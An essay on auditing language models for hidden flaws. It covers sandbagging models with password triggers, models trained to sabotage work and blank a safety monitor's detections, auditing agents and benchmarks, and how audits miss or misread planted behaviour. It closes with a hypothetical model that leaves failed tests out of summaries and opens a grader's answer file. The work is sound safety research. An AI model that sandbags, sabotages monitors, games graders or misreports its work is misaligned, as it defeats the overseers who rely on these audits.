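A dangerous model that hides what it can do might look harmless in a safety test. The red team trained two such sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak. Each had a "password", a detail of the input that restored its full performance, so the trainers could prove it still had the ability. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless its input began with a string of otherwise unused tokens. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation; changing this to two spaces restored its full performance.

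The three harmless models were decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, a habit that had set off deception probes in other models. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that do nothing, which could make it look like a larger model performing badly.

The blue team knew that it was looking for sandbagging, but not which models did it, on which tests, or how the trainers had instilled it. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try out prompts and apply deception probes. It judged all three harmless models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. It put the chance at 25% for Cedar, which was sandbagging, and called Cedar the only model that should be deployed. The team was right only about Oak, which was also sandbagging, but it was most suspicious about a general reasoning test on which Oak was not.

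In a second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single correct answer, which revealed that it had been hiding its ability. The team also cleared Maple. But the team had no time to try this training on Oak's hacking exercises, and it lowered its suspicion of Oak to 49%. Its final verdicts were right for two of the five models.

Tossing a coin for each model would give one or no correct answers about 19% of the time, so the first score is not enough to show that the methods were worse than guessing. The team's confidence is more informative than the score. Its members were looking for deliberate failure, and harmless oddities resembled it. Taylor and colleagues blame overreliance on transcripts and prompting, in which the planted habits made harmless models seem suspicious. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted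 to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust the probes enough to use them.

Afterwards the researchers found ways the blue team might have done better. For instance, Maple's probe scores had looked high only compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared when they used a larger, more varied set. But by then they knew Maple was harmless. They warn that this later success is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won, since people who know the answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer.

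### Three saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs on its new models before release. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. Petri, an automated tester, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to label each model a saboteur or benign.

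He labelled all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. In one transcript, a user asks a saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, and the saboteur makes the monitor's detection functions return empty results.

Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right 1 time in 32. If Bowman knew that exactly three were saboteurs, he had only ten possible sets to choose from, and a guess would succeed 1 time in 10. He gave each model its own label and probability, which is consistent with the 1 in 32 figure but does not rule out that he knew the total, so 1 in 10 is the safer figure. His score alone is therefore weak evidence that he wasn't guessing. The transcripts are much stronger evidence, because Bowman found several examples of open sabotage for every saboteur and could not substantiate a clear case against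 either benign model.

The automated agent did worse alone. Its summary report and average scores singled out only one saboteur, whose trainers had told it to do as much damage as possible. The agent had usually scored the other two models' incriminating transcripts correctly, but these got lost when it combined thousands of results, because even the benign models occasionally misbehaved erratically. Bowman found these two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Two hours for 2,100 transcripts is about 3.4 seconds each, so he also depended on the agent's scores to choose which ones to read.

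The agent's result of one in three depended in large part on the choice of benign models. Treutlein and colleagues note that if these models had behaved as well as the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

Much of the difference between the two outcomes is probably because the sandbagging game's red team had built its models to defeat the auditors, while nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit. Treutlein and colleagues describe their game as a test of basic cases, and expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

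### Auditors that can play again

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start each attempt without that knowledge, so researchers can repeat the game and measure how often the agent succeeds. In 2025, Anthropic presented three auditing agents that it had tested on planted flaws.

The first, an investigator, played the game that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams, and won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, much as Wason's students did. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. This helps with fixation because each investigator forms its first idea independently. It would help less if they all started with the same wrong idea, as the agents in the NLA researchers' audit did when they went straight to the later training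 data.

The second agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations with the target to look for concerning behaviour that nobody has specified. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many worrying transcripts that a person then had to review.

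Anthropic acknowledges that it used the hidden-goal game both to develop the investigator agent and to test it. The people who wrote the agent's instructions knew the answer, although the agent was not told. Revising instructions until an agent does better on one game may unintentionally give it part of the solution. Anthropic took measures against this but still lists it as a limitation.

### AuditBench

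A success rate on one planted flaw may depend more on that flaw than on the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built the 56 models in AuditBench, released in March 2026, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. They trained each model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Before this second step, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

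The auditing agent examined every model 16 times in each of 13 tool settings, for a total of 11,648 audits. In the basic setting it could only chat with the target, and each of the other settings added one tool. With chat alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time according to the March announcement and 35.5% according to the paper. Three of the tools each raised the success rate above 50%, to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

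Each of the three uses a second language model to write many varied inputs, then makes the target respond in an unusual way: by continuing plain text, by writing the user's side of a conversation, or by starting its reply with words the tool supplies. None of them reads internal states. Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with models that were already easier to audit.

These percentages also depend on the scoring. The agent needs only one of its ten guesses to be right, so nine wrong guesses don't lower its score. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the agent is never penalised for suspecting a model without one. AuditBench therefore measures well how often an agent misses a planted behaviour, but it provides almost no information about false alarms, which ruined the blue team's score in the sandbagging game.

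### When good evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without an agent. They applied a tool to a model and asked a language model to judge whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well on this test did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

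One is that agents often don't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never called it. When agents could choose the first words of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. The versions of these tools that use a second language model are more successful, partly because that model does this work for the agent.

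A tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the chat-only agent. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as a drive for self-preservation, which the chat-only agent hardly ever raised.

The remaining cause is that agents misinterpret what they see. One AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery and missed the behaviour.

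This last cause has most to do with expectations. A judge who knows that the answer is "growing enthusiasm" only has to check whether the summary mentions it, while an agent has to pick it out from everything else the summary mentions. Suppose a tool lists 50 features, only one of them relevant, and the agent has time to follow up five. An agent choosing at random will try the relevant one 10% of the time, whereas the judge will spot it every time. Only a blind test can therefore measure whether an auditor would recognise the evidence, because a judge who knows the answer is just checking that the evidence is there.

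### What blinding leaves in place

Blinding stops auditors from steering towards a known answer, but auditors in a game still expect to find something. The instructions for AuditBench's agent are to identify the planted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) prints a blind AI auditor's prompt, which states that the target may have "exactly one specific hidden behavior". The auditor may answer that there is none, but the prompt also asks for a decisive choice "even if the evidence is weak", so the auditor has little reason to withhold a guess.

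Games with clean models can measure how much harm this does. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a careful one with models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could see only the models' predictions, so this was not an interpretability audit, but the design would suit one. Liu and Yang trained eight models and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. A flaw could be an underestimate of risk for one group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point.

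GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and put it first on its list of problems in 68. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, although the prompt said that the list could be empty. In 11 of those 21, the first problem on the list could not be found in the model in a later check.

The prompt also helped Astra by naming the three kinds of flaw. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote with those kinds in mind found all 24 flaws. They concede that their study does not show what the auditor would find without being told the kind of flaw. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* similarly reports that effective audits of language models in its own games needed hints about the harmful behaviour.

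Information can also reach auditors by accident. Before their first run, Liu and Yang found that the error messages from the auditor's tool exposed the layer of code that added the planted flaw. They removed the leak, recorded every call to the tool, and used a program to check for attempts to inspect the tool or the model instead of querying it. The program found none in the audits that allowed only queries.

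An AI auditor may have read about the test during training. All the AuditBench models play the same fictional assistant, PRISM-4 from Nexus Research, and the list of 14 behaviours is public. An agent that recognised the name and remembered the list could submit ten of the 14 and be right 71% of the time without examining the model, a higher score than any tool in the benchmark achieved. The chat-only agent scored 35.5%, which suggests that it did not do this, but newer models will have had more chances to read about AuditBench.

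Graders cannot be blind in the same way, since they need the answer to mark the reports. A grader who knows that a model argues against AI regulation may accept "the model has political opinions" as a hit, even though a reader without the answer would learn little from it. Liu and Yang dealt with this by fixing their marking rules before any audit and having a program apply them. Fixed rules keep graders from favouring the answer they know, but graders then cannot correct a poor rule. Liu and Yang's rules fit badly, as 60% of the reported problems that the program could check failed, and most of these were real irregularities in the model that were smaller than the rules required.

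### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Trainers can plant only behaviours they have thought of. This applies to all 14 behaviours in AuditBench, so scores on it don't measure how well an audit would find a danger that the researchers did not anticipate.

Even a flaw of the right kind may be unrealistically easy or hard to find because of how the trainers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers, whichever method was used. For two of the interpretability tools tested, activation oracles and steering, a language model that had not been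 told the quirk tried to guess it from the tool's output, and another that had been told graded the guess.

The tools still revealed some versions much more easily than others. No ranking of the seven training methods held for every quirk, tool and base model, but quirks that the researchers worked into a model's normal training were often harder to find than quirks they added afterwards, and quirks that one model had learned by imitating another were usually harder still. A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on how the trainers instilled the quirk. AuditBench shows the same effect on larger models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits with the easiest combination of training methods and in 22.2% with the hardest.

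Many researchers suspect that games make audits look too easy, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves obvious traces. Taylor and Bloom think games could make audits look either too easy or too hard. Their own sandbaggers did not need to reason about when to underperform. A real sandbagger might have to, and auditors could then catch it by reading its reasoning, but it might also notice what the auditors were doing and adapt. *How to train your model organism* proposes training model organisms to meet several measures of realism as well as to show the flaw. It finds that these measures correlate with how auditing tools perform, but warns that researchers could end up optimising the measures instead of realism.

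The main defence of planted flaws is that nothing else allows scoring. Anthropic grants that artificial behaviours may not represent real ones, but points out that they provide a known truth to measure an auditor's findings against. Researchers know only about the natural flaws that someone has already found, so they cannot count the ones that everyone missed. This is a strong argument for playing the games, but it does not show that the scores apply to other flaws. If a tool raises an agent's success from 35% to 58% on planted behaviours, it is probably useful for behaviours planted in similar ways, but the agent would not necessarily find 58% of the problems in a new model. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether even the improvement would carry over to natural behaviours. Their CHIVE system does use natural behaviours, but only those that a model has already flagged as odd.

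### A sealed envelope

Physicists have run a more demanding kind of blind test. LIGO, a pair of detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, is built to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as the collision of two black holes. Until 2015 nobody had directly detected one, so the analysts had no real example to practise on. According to LIGO, a few members of the collaboration were therefore allowed to secretly add fake signals to the data. They could add none, one or several, and they sealed the details in an envelope until the analysis was complete. They made each signal by moving the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011).

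On 16 September 2010, a strong signal appeared. The scientists knew it might be a fake but treated it as real. They alerted astronomers, who searched the sky with telescopes. They also calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. In Nautilus, members of the team recall working on the signal for six months and agonising over whether to put "discovery" or "evidence" in their paper's title. The collaboration voted unanimously that the work was good enough to announce. In March 2011, they opened the envelope in front of some 300 people and learned that the signal was a fake.

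Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, describes how not knowing whether a signal was fake counteracted confirmation bias. Scientists who hoped for a Nobel Prize had to consider that the signal might be fake, while those who wanted to dismiss it and get some sleep had to consider that it might be real. Audit games do not have this effect because the auditors know they are in a game. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes an earlier challenge in which the analysts also did not know whether there were any fake signals. An AI developer could do the equivalent by occasionally adding a saboteur to its queue of real audits without telling the auditors.

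Secret injections also test parts of the procedure that nobody thought to question. In one of the earlier exercises, a fake signal arrived while the ground was shaking near the Louisiana detector. As *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) recounts, a data-quality rule had already rejected that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates. Analysts found it only when they examined the rejected data, after the details of the injections had come out. Audits have similar filters. AuditBench's SAE tool assumes that positions in a text are noise if their active features do not share a theme, and discards them, so the agent would never see a flaw that appeared only there.

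The people who plant the signal can make mistakes too. In 2010, LIGO's analysts concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of the constellation Canis Major. According to the envelope, the planted signal represented a black hole merging with a neutron star in a different part of the sky. The injection software contained a sign error and an outdated model of the wave. Once the analysts allowed for these, they recovered the right values. The trainers of a language model have less control over what they plant, and nobody can list everything that a model has learned. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models may have problems left over from the original model, so an agent could report a real flaw and still fail the audit.

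LIGO had a great advantage over AI auditors because Einstein's theory predicts what a merger should look like in the data. No theory predicts what a scheming model's activations should look like, so finding a planted schemer may be poor preparation for finding a real one. Even LIGO could not prepare for everything. Weinstein recalls a search of data from 2003 in which the analysts had fixed all their rules in advance, and the only event that passed was the noise of a propeller plane flying low over the Washington detector. Nobody had written a rule for this because private planes were not allowed there, but the pilot was lost. The collaboration then argued at length about whether it could exclude the event after seeing it.

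Secret tests also make people slower to believe a real alarm. When the first real gravitational wave arrived on 14 September 2015, many and perhaps all of the scientists who knew of it assumed that it was another fake, according to a technical report by LIGO, although nobody had injected a signal. The scientists checked the channel that records injections and even considered whether a disgruntled former employee could have planted the signal and hidden the evidence. AI developers who ran secret drills would risk the same reaction to a real saboteur. Their auditors would need to do as LIGO did in 2010 and treat every alarm as real until they were told whether it was a drill.

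## Other safeguards against confirmation bias

Planted flaws and secret drills measure how often auditors make mistakes, but they do little to prevent a mistake in a given audit. Researchers in medicine, physics and forensic science have developed procedures meant to prevent such mistakes. Each procedure blocks a particular kind of error, so an audit that adopts only one is still vulnerable to other kinds.

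### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study file a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before the data can influence either. This prevents them from choosing an analysis because it gives the result they wanted and then presenting it as the one they had planned all along.

Some of the evidence for registration comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers began to register such trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Ordinary care also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

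A comparison from psychology avoids that problem. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, so this gap doesn't measure bias alone either, but the two comparisons have different weaknesses and point in the same direction.

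A registered plan does little to prevent bias if nobody compares it with the finished paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered outcomes and found that 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter.

In an audit, preregistration belongs between the exploratory and confirmatory stages. The plan must cover choices specific to interpretability, such as the layer, the tokens, the tool and the rule for what counts as a hit. An auditor with four plausible layers, three ways of averaging over tokens and two grading rubrics has 24 versions of the same test. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% threshold by luck would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The versions overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

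Planning an audit in advance takes time and makes the audit less flexible. Plans for a new model will often be wrong, because nobody yet knows which layer carries the relevant information. An auditor can depart from the plan, but then has to say so, and the result is somewhat weaker evidence.

The usual objection to preregistration is that it discourages exploration. The neuroscientist Sophie Scott raised it in a 2013 article, *Pre-registration would put science in chains*. Much good research does not set out to test a hypothesis, and such research may lose standing in a system built around registered plans. Nosek and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, reply that preregistration only labels work as exploratory or confirmatory and leaves researchers free to explore as much as they like.

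The reply is correct about what preregistration requires, but whether people go on exploring depends on how work labeled "exploratory" is treated. If a developer's release decision counts only confirmed findings, auditors will learn to spend their time on those. But an unanticipated danger will almost certainly turn up first as an exploratory note, so an audit needs a rule for acting on such notes. For example, a transcript in which the model deletes its own logs is a reason to delay a release even if nobody predicted it.

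### Blind analysis

Preregistration works poorly when analysts cannot make sensible decisions without looking at the data. Physicists often face this problem because they have to find faults in a detector and decide which events to discard. They let analysts see the data but hide which way the result is coming out until the method is fixed. Unlike a blind audit game, this approach does not require a planted flaw.

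People look for mistakes when an answer surprises them and stop looking when it matches their expectations, so mistakes that favour the expected answer survive. Blind analysis prevents this. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) describes an early example. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass, and the answer depended on an angle in the apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle roughly 340 degrees, and measured it exactly only when the rest of the work was finished. Until then he could not calculate the ratio, so he could not adjust his work to produce the value he expected.

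Modern experiments do this with software. In the KTeV experiment at Fermilab, which measured a small difference between matter and antimatter, the analysts saw only

$$x_{\text{shown}} = s\,x + C$$

where $x$ was the true result, $C$ was a secret constant and $s$ was secretly either 1 or −1. The same trick would work for an audit that compares how often two models deceive users. Say the analysts see a difference of 6.1 percentage points, and it falls to 4.9 when they exclude a dozen garbled transcripts. Without knowing $s$, they cannot tell whether the exclusion made the new model look better or worse, so they have to decide on the merits of the transcripts.

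In *Blind analysis*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urge other sciences to adopt such methods. They describe several ways to hide a result, including adding noise, shifting values and swapping the labels of experimental groups. In their view, blind analysis has an advantage over preregistration because analysts can respond to problems they discover in the data.

The best evidence that such knowledge distorts results comes from medicine. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. Assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Both groups judged the same trials, so differences between trials cannot explain this.

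*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (Sarafoglou et al., 2023) studied 120 teams analysing the same data. Of these, 61 preregistered their analysis and 59 used blinding, developing their analysis on an altered copy of the data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and the two methods took about the same amount of time. This is good evidence that blinding is practical, but it does not show that the blinded teams' answers were more accurate.

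The simplest way to blind an interpretability audit is to swap labels. Auditors who name SAE features should not know whether a feature is more active in the new model or the old one. This makes them less likely to give a feature a sinister name just because it is more active in the new model.

Blinding also hides clues that something has broken. An analyst who sees that a model supposedly deceives 140% of users will look for a bug at once, but may not if blinding has shifted the figure. LIGO's analysts had a related problem when they unblinded a search and found a signal caused by a passing aeroplane. Any correction made after people have seen the result looks like an excuse, even when it is right.

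### Staged release of context

In forensic science, the information that biases examiners usually comes from outside the data. For example, a fingerprint examiner may hear that the suspect has confessed and then see a match in a smudged print.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, arranged for five experienced fingerprint examiners to receive a pair of prints that each had judged a match about five years earlier. The examiners did not know this and believed the prints came from a notorious error, in which the FBI had linked an innocent American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Only one still called the prints a match. Three said they did not match, and one could not decide. The sample was tiny and the false story was unusually strong, but four of the five departed from their own earlier judgement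 of the same prints.

DNA analysis can also leave room for judgement when a sample mixes several people's DNA. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, gave a sample from a rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts had concluded that they could not exclude a suspect. Of the 17, one agreed, four called the evidence inconclusive, and 12 excluded the suspect. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the analysts' training rather than in what they knew about the case.

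Dror and other forensic scientists recommend releasing information in stages, a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features, then sees the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the earlier notes within limits, but the original version stays on file. This keeps examiners from finding in a blurred mark the details they have just seen in a clear print. The experiments above are stronger evidence that the bias exists than that this remedy works, and the remedy has been tested far less.

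Auditors who use an NLA could copy the procedure almost exactly. They would read the explanations of some activations, write down what these suggest, and only then read the transcript. A reader who starts with the transcript already has a story in mind and can read it into vague text about "tension" or "hidden motives". The dated notes would also show what the NLA contributed beyond the transcript, which is what the CHIVE comparison set out to measure.

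Staging requires an extra person to hold the context and decide when to release it, because that person cannot also be a naive reader.

### Several teams with the same material

A team may follow its plan faithfully and still get an answer that depends on the plan. The only way to learn how much is to have other people make the choices that went into it.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) sent the same brain scans to 70 teams. The scans came from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and the teams tested nine hypotheses about which brain regions respond to possible gains and losses. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. About 6% did for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% did for each of the remaining five. On average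 across the nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority.

Many of the teams had nearly the same picture of brain activity partway through and diverged later, when they set thresholds and decided where a region ends. Auditors should expect similar disagreements. Two teams could have almost identical activations and still disagree about whether a model is aware of being tested, because they used different thresholds for counting it as aware.

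It is less clear that expectations cause such disagreements. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine did not, but the analysts' prior beliefs did not readily explain the difference. Beliefs mattered more in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024), which studied 71 teams that used the same data to ask whether immigration weakens public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams that opposed it, and the two groups had chosen different methods. This may be because people care more about immigration policy than about referees. Opinions about whether AI is dangerous are probably more like opinions about immigration, so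 an audit should include people who disagree about the danger.

AI agents make it cheap to run extra audit teams, and pooling the results of many agents has raised the success rate in a game where auditors search for a model's hidden goal. Deciding what to do when teams disagree is harder. For example, five independent teams might each have a 40% chance of catching a certain problem when it is present and a 10% chance of reporting it when it is absent.

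| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of catching the problem | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One team working alone | 40% | 10% |
| Any of the five teams | 92% | 41% |
| At least three of the five | 32% | 0.9% |

A majority vote is worse at catching this problem than a single team. Voting suits questions like the ones about brain regions, where most competent teams should find a real effect, but it is a bad way to handle a danger that most teams overlook. An auditor would do better to treat one team's report as a hypothesis and test it. The 92% figure also assumes that the teams are independent, which isn't true of five copies of the same agent or five teams that receive the same list of worries from the developer.

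### Auditors from outside

Developers have reasons to hope that an audit finds nothing, and none of the procedures described so far removes those reasons. An outside auditor can prevent ambiguous evidence from being read in the developer's favour, provided the auditor doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

How outside auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the outside firms that measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers still used outside auditors but assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and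 rechecked some of their measurements. False reports of compliance became about 80% less common, and the factories polluted less.

AI developers began to admit outside auditors on a larger scale in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to that of employees. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand and decides what falls within them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists the company's examples, including customer data, privileged legal material and information about its models' architecture.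 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The architecture category could matter especially for interpretability, since a finding about a model's internal states is hard to explain without describing the model.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The detailed terms differ by assessor. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and sees the report in advance. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

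Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits of its work. Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The main audience for the work of Goodfire, the assessor that will analyse models' internal states, is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

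These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. But a right to publish is less useful if readers can't see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader would be useful.

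By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have vetoed the whole document. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Outsiders with deeper access see more confidential information, so they can publish a smaller share of the evidence that convinced them.

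Deeper access does not seem to have made METR deferential to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The objection about authority is strong because AI developers still choose their auditors, whereas the factories in the Gujarat experiment could not dismiss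 theirs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and no standard for what they should see or report.

Social ties are a separate concern because even an honest outsider may share the developer's picture of what a dangerous model looks like. Independence removes a motive for bias but not these shared assumptions. The scope of an audit can also narrow the search. Apollo Research will assess four claims, such as that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. This follows a design from its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Like preregistration, the design puts claims on record before the test, but it does not cover dangers outside those claims. In a broader project at OpenAI, METR will set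 its own priorities within one large training run and look for failures that existing tests missed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company against established rules, but the rules for assessing this risk are still being worked out. Cotra wants developers to publish the evidence so that many researchers can judge it. This would amount to a study by many teams, which redacting the evidence prevents.

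### When safeguards conflict

Hiding context from investigators reduces bias, but it can also hide the anomaly. For example, an investigator can recognize that Russian answers are odd only after seeing that the questions were in English. METR's investigators misread "PHASEONE" because they had too little context.

In 2015, the US National Commission on Forensic Science recommended that examiners rely only on information relevant to their task. A fingerprint examiner, for example, should consider the condition of the surface the print was left on but not a suspect's confession, even though the confession bears on guilt. The rule works because the examiner has a fixed task, which is to say whether two prints match. An auditor looking for a danger that nobody has described cannot know in advance which facts will be relevant, so the auditor should receive context late in the search rather than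 not at all.

Embedding evaluators with a developer's staff works against these safeguards. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good case for embedding, since tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose earlier, like the attack on Hugging Face. But evaluators who spend months among a developer's staff will also absorb their ideas about which oddities are harmless. An evaluation organization could have a few of its people work off-site and read transcripts without hearing those ideas.

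### A protocol for one new model

In the following hypothetical audit, a developer is about to release a coding assistant. A custodian at an outside evaluator holds the secrets. One search team comes from the developer and another from outside. A prompt writer, three readers and an analyst take no part in the search. Before the audit starts, the developer and the evaluator agree in writing on what the developer may redact.

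| Step | Who acts | What they know | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Custodian | Everything, including which of models X and Y is the new one | Nothing is hidden |
| 2. Search | Both teams, separately | Transcripts and activations from X and Y | Which model is new, what worries the developer, what the other team has noted |
| 3. Add context | Both teams, separately | System prompts and tools, then training history, then the developer's worries and which model is new | What the other team has noted |
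| 4. Register | Both teams, together | Both sets of notes | Any result from new prompts |
| 5. Write prompts | Prompt writer | The predictions and the rival explanations | The transcripts from the search |
| 6. Mark and analyse | Readers and analyst | Readers know the marking rule; the analyst also knows the plan | Which model produced which transcript; readers also do not know the prediction |
| 7. Unblind and report | Custodian, then everyone in the audit | Everything | The public does not see what the developer redacts |

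In step 2, the developer's team notes that X sometimes leaves failed tests out of its end-of-session summaries. In step 3, they learn that the system prompt limits summaries to 100 words. If they had known this from the start, they might not have recorded the omission. They keep the note and add the word limit as an alternative explanation.

Context has the opposite effect on the outside team. They ignored X's opening of a file called "b_final.json" until they learned that it contained the automatic grader's answers. Anyone can confirm this in the session log, so the custodian tells the developer immediately. The custodian does not tell the other team until step 4.

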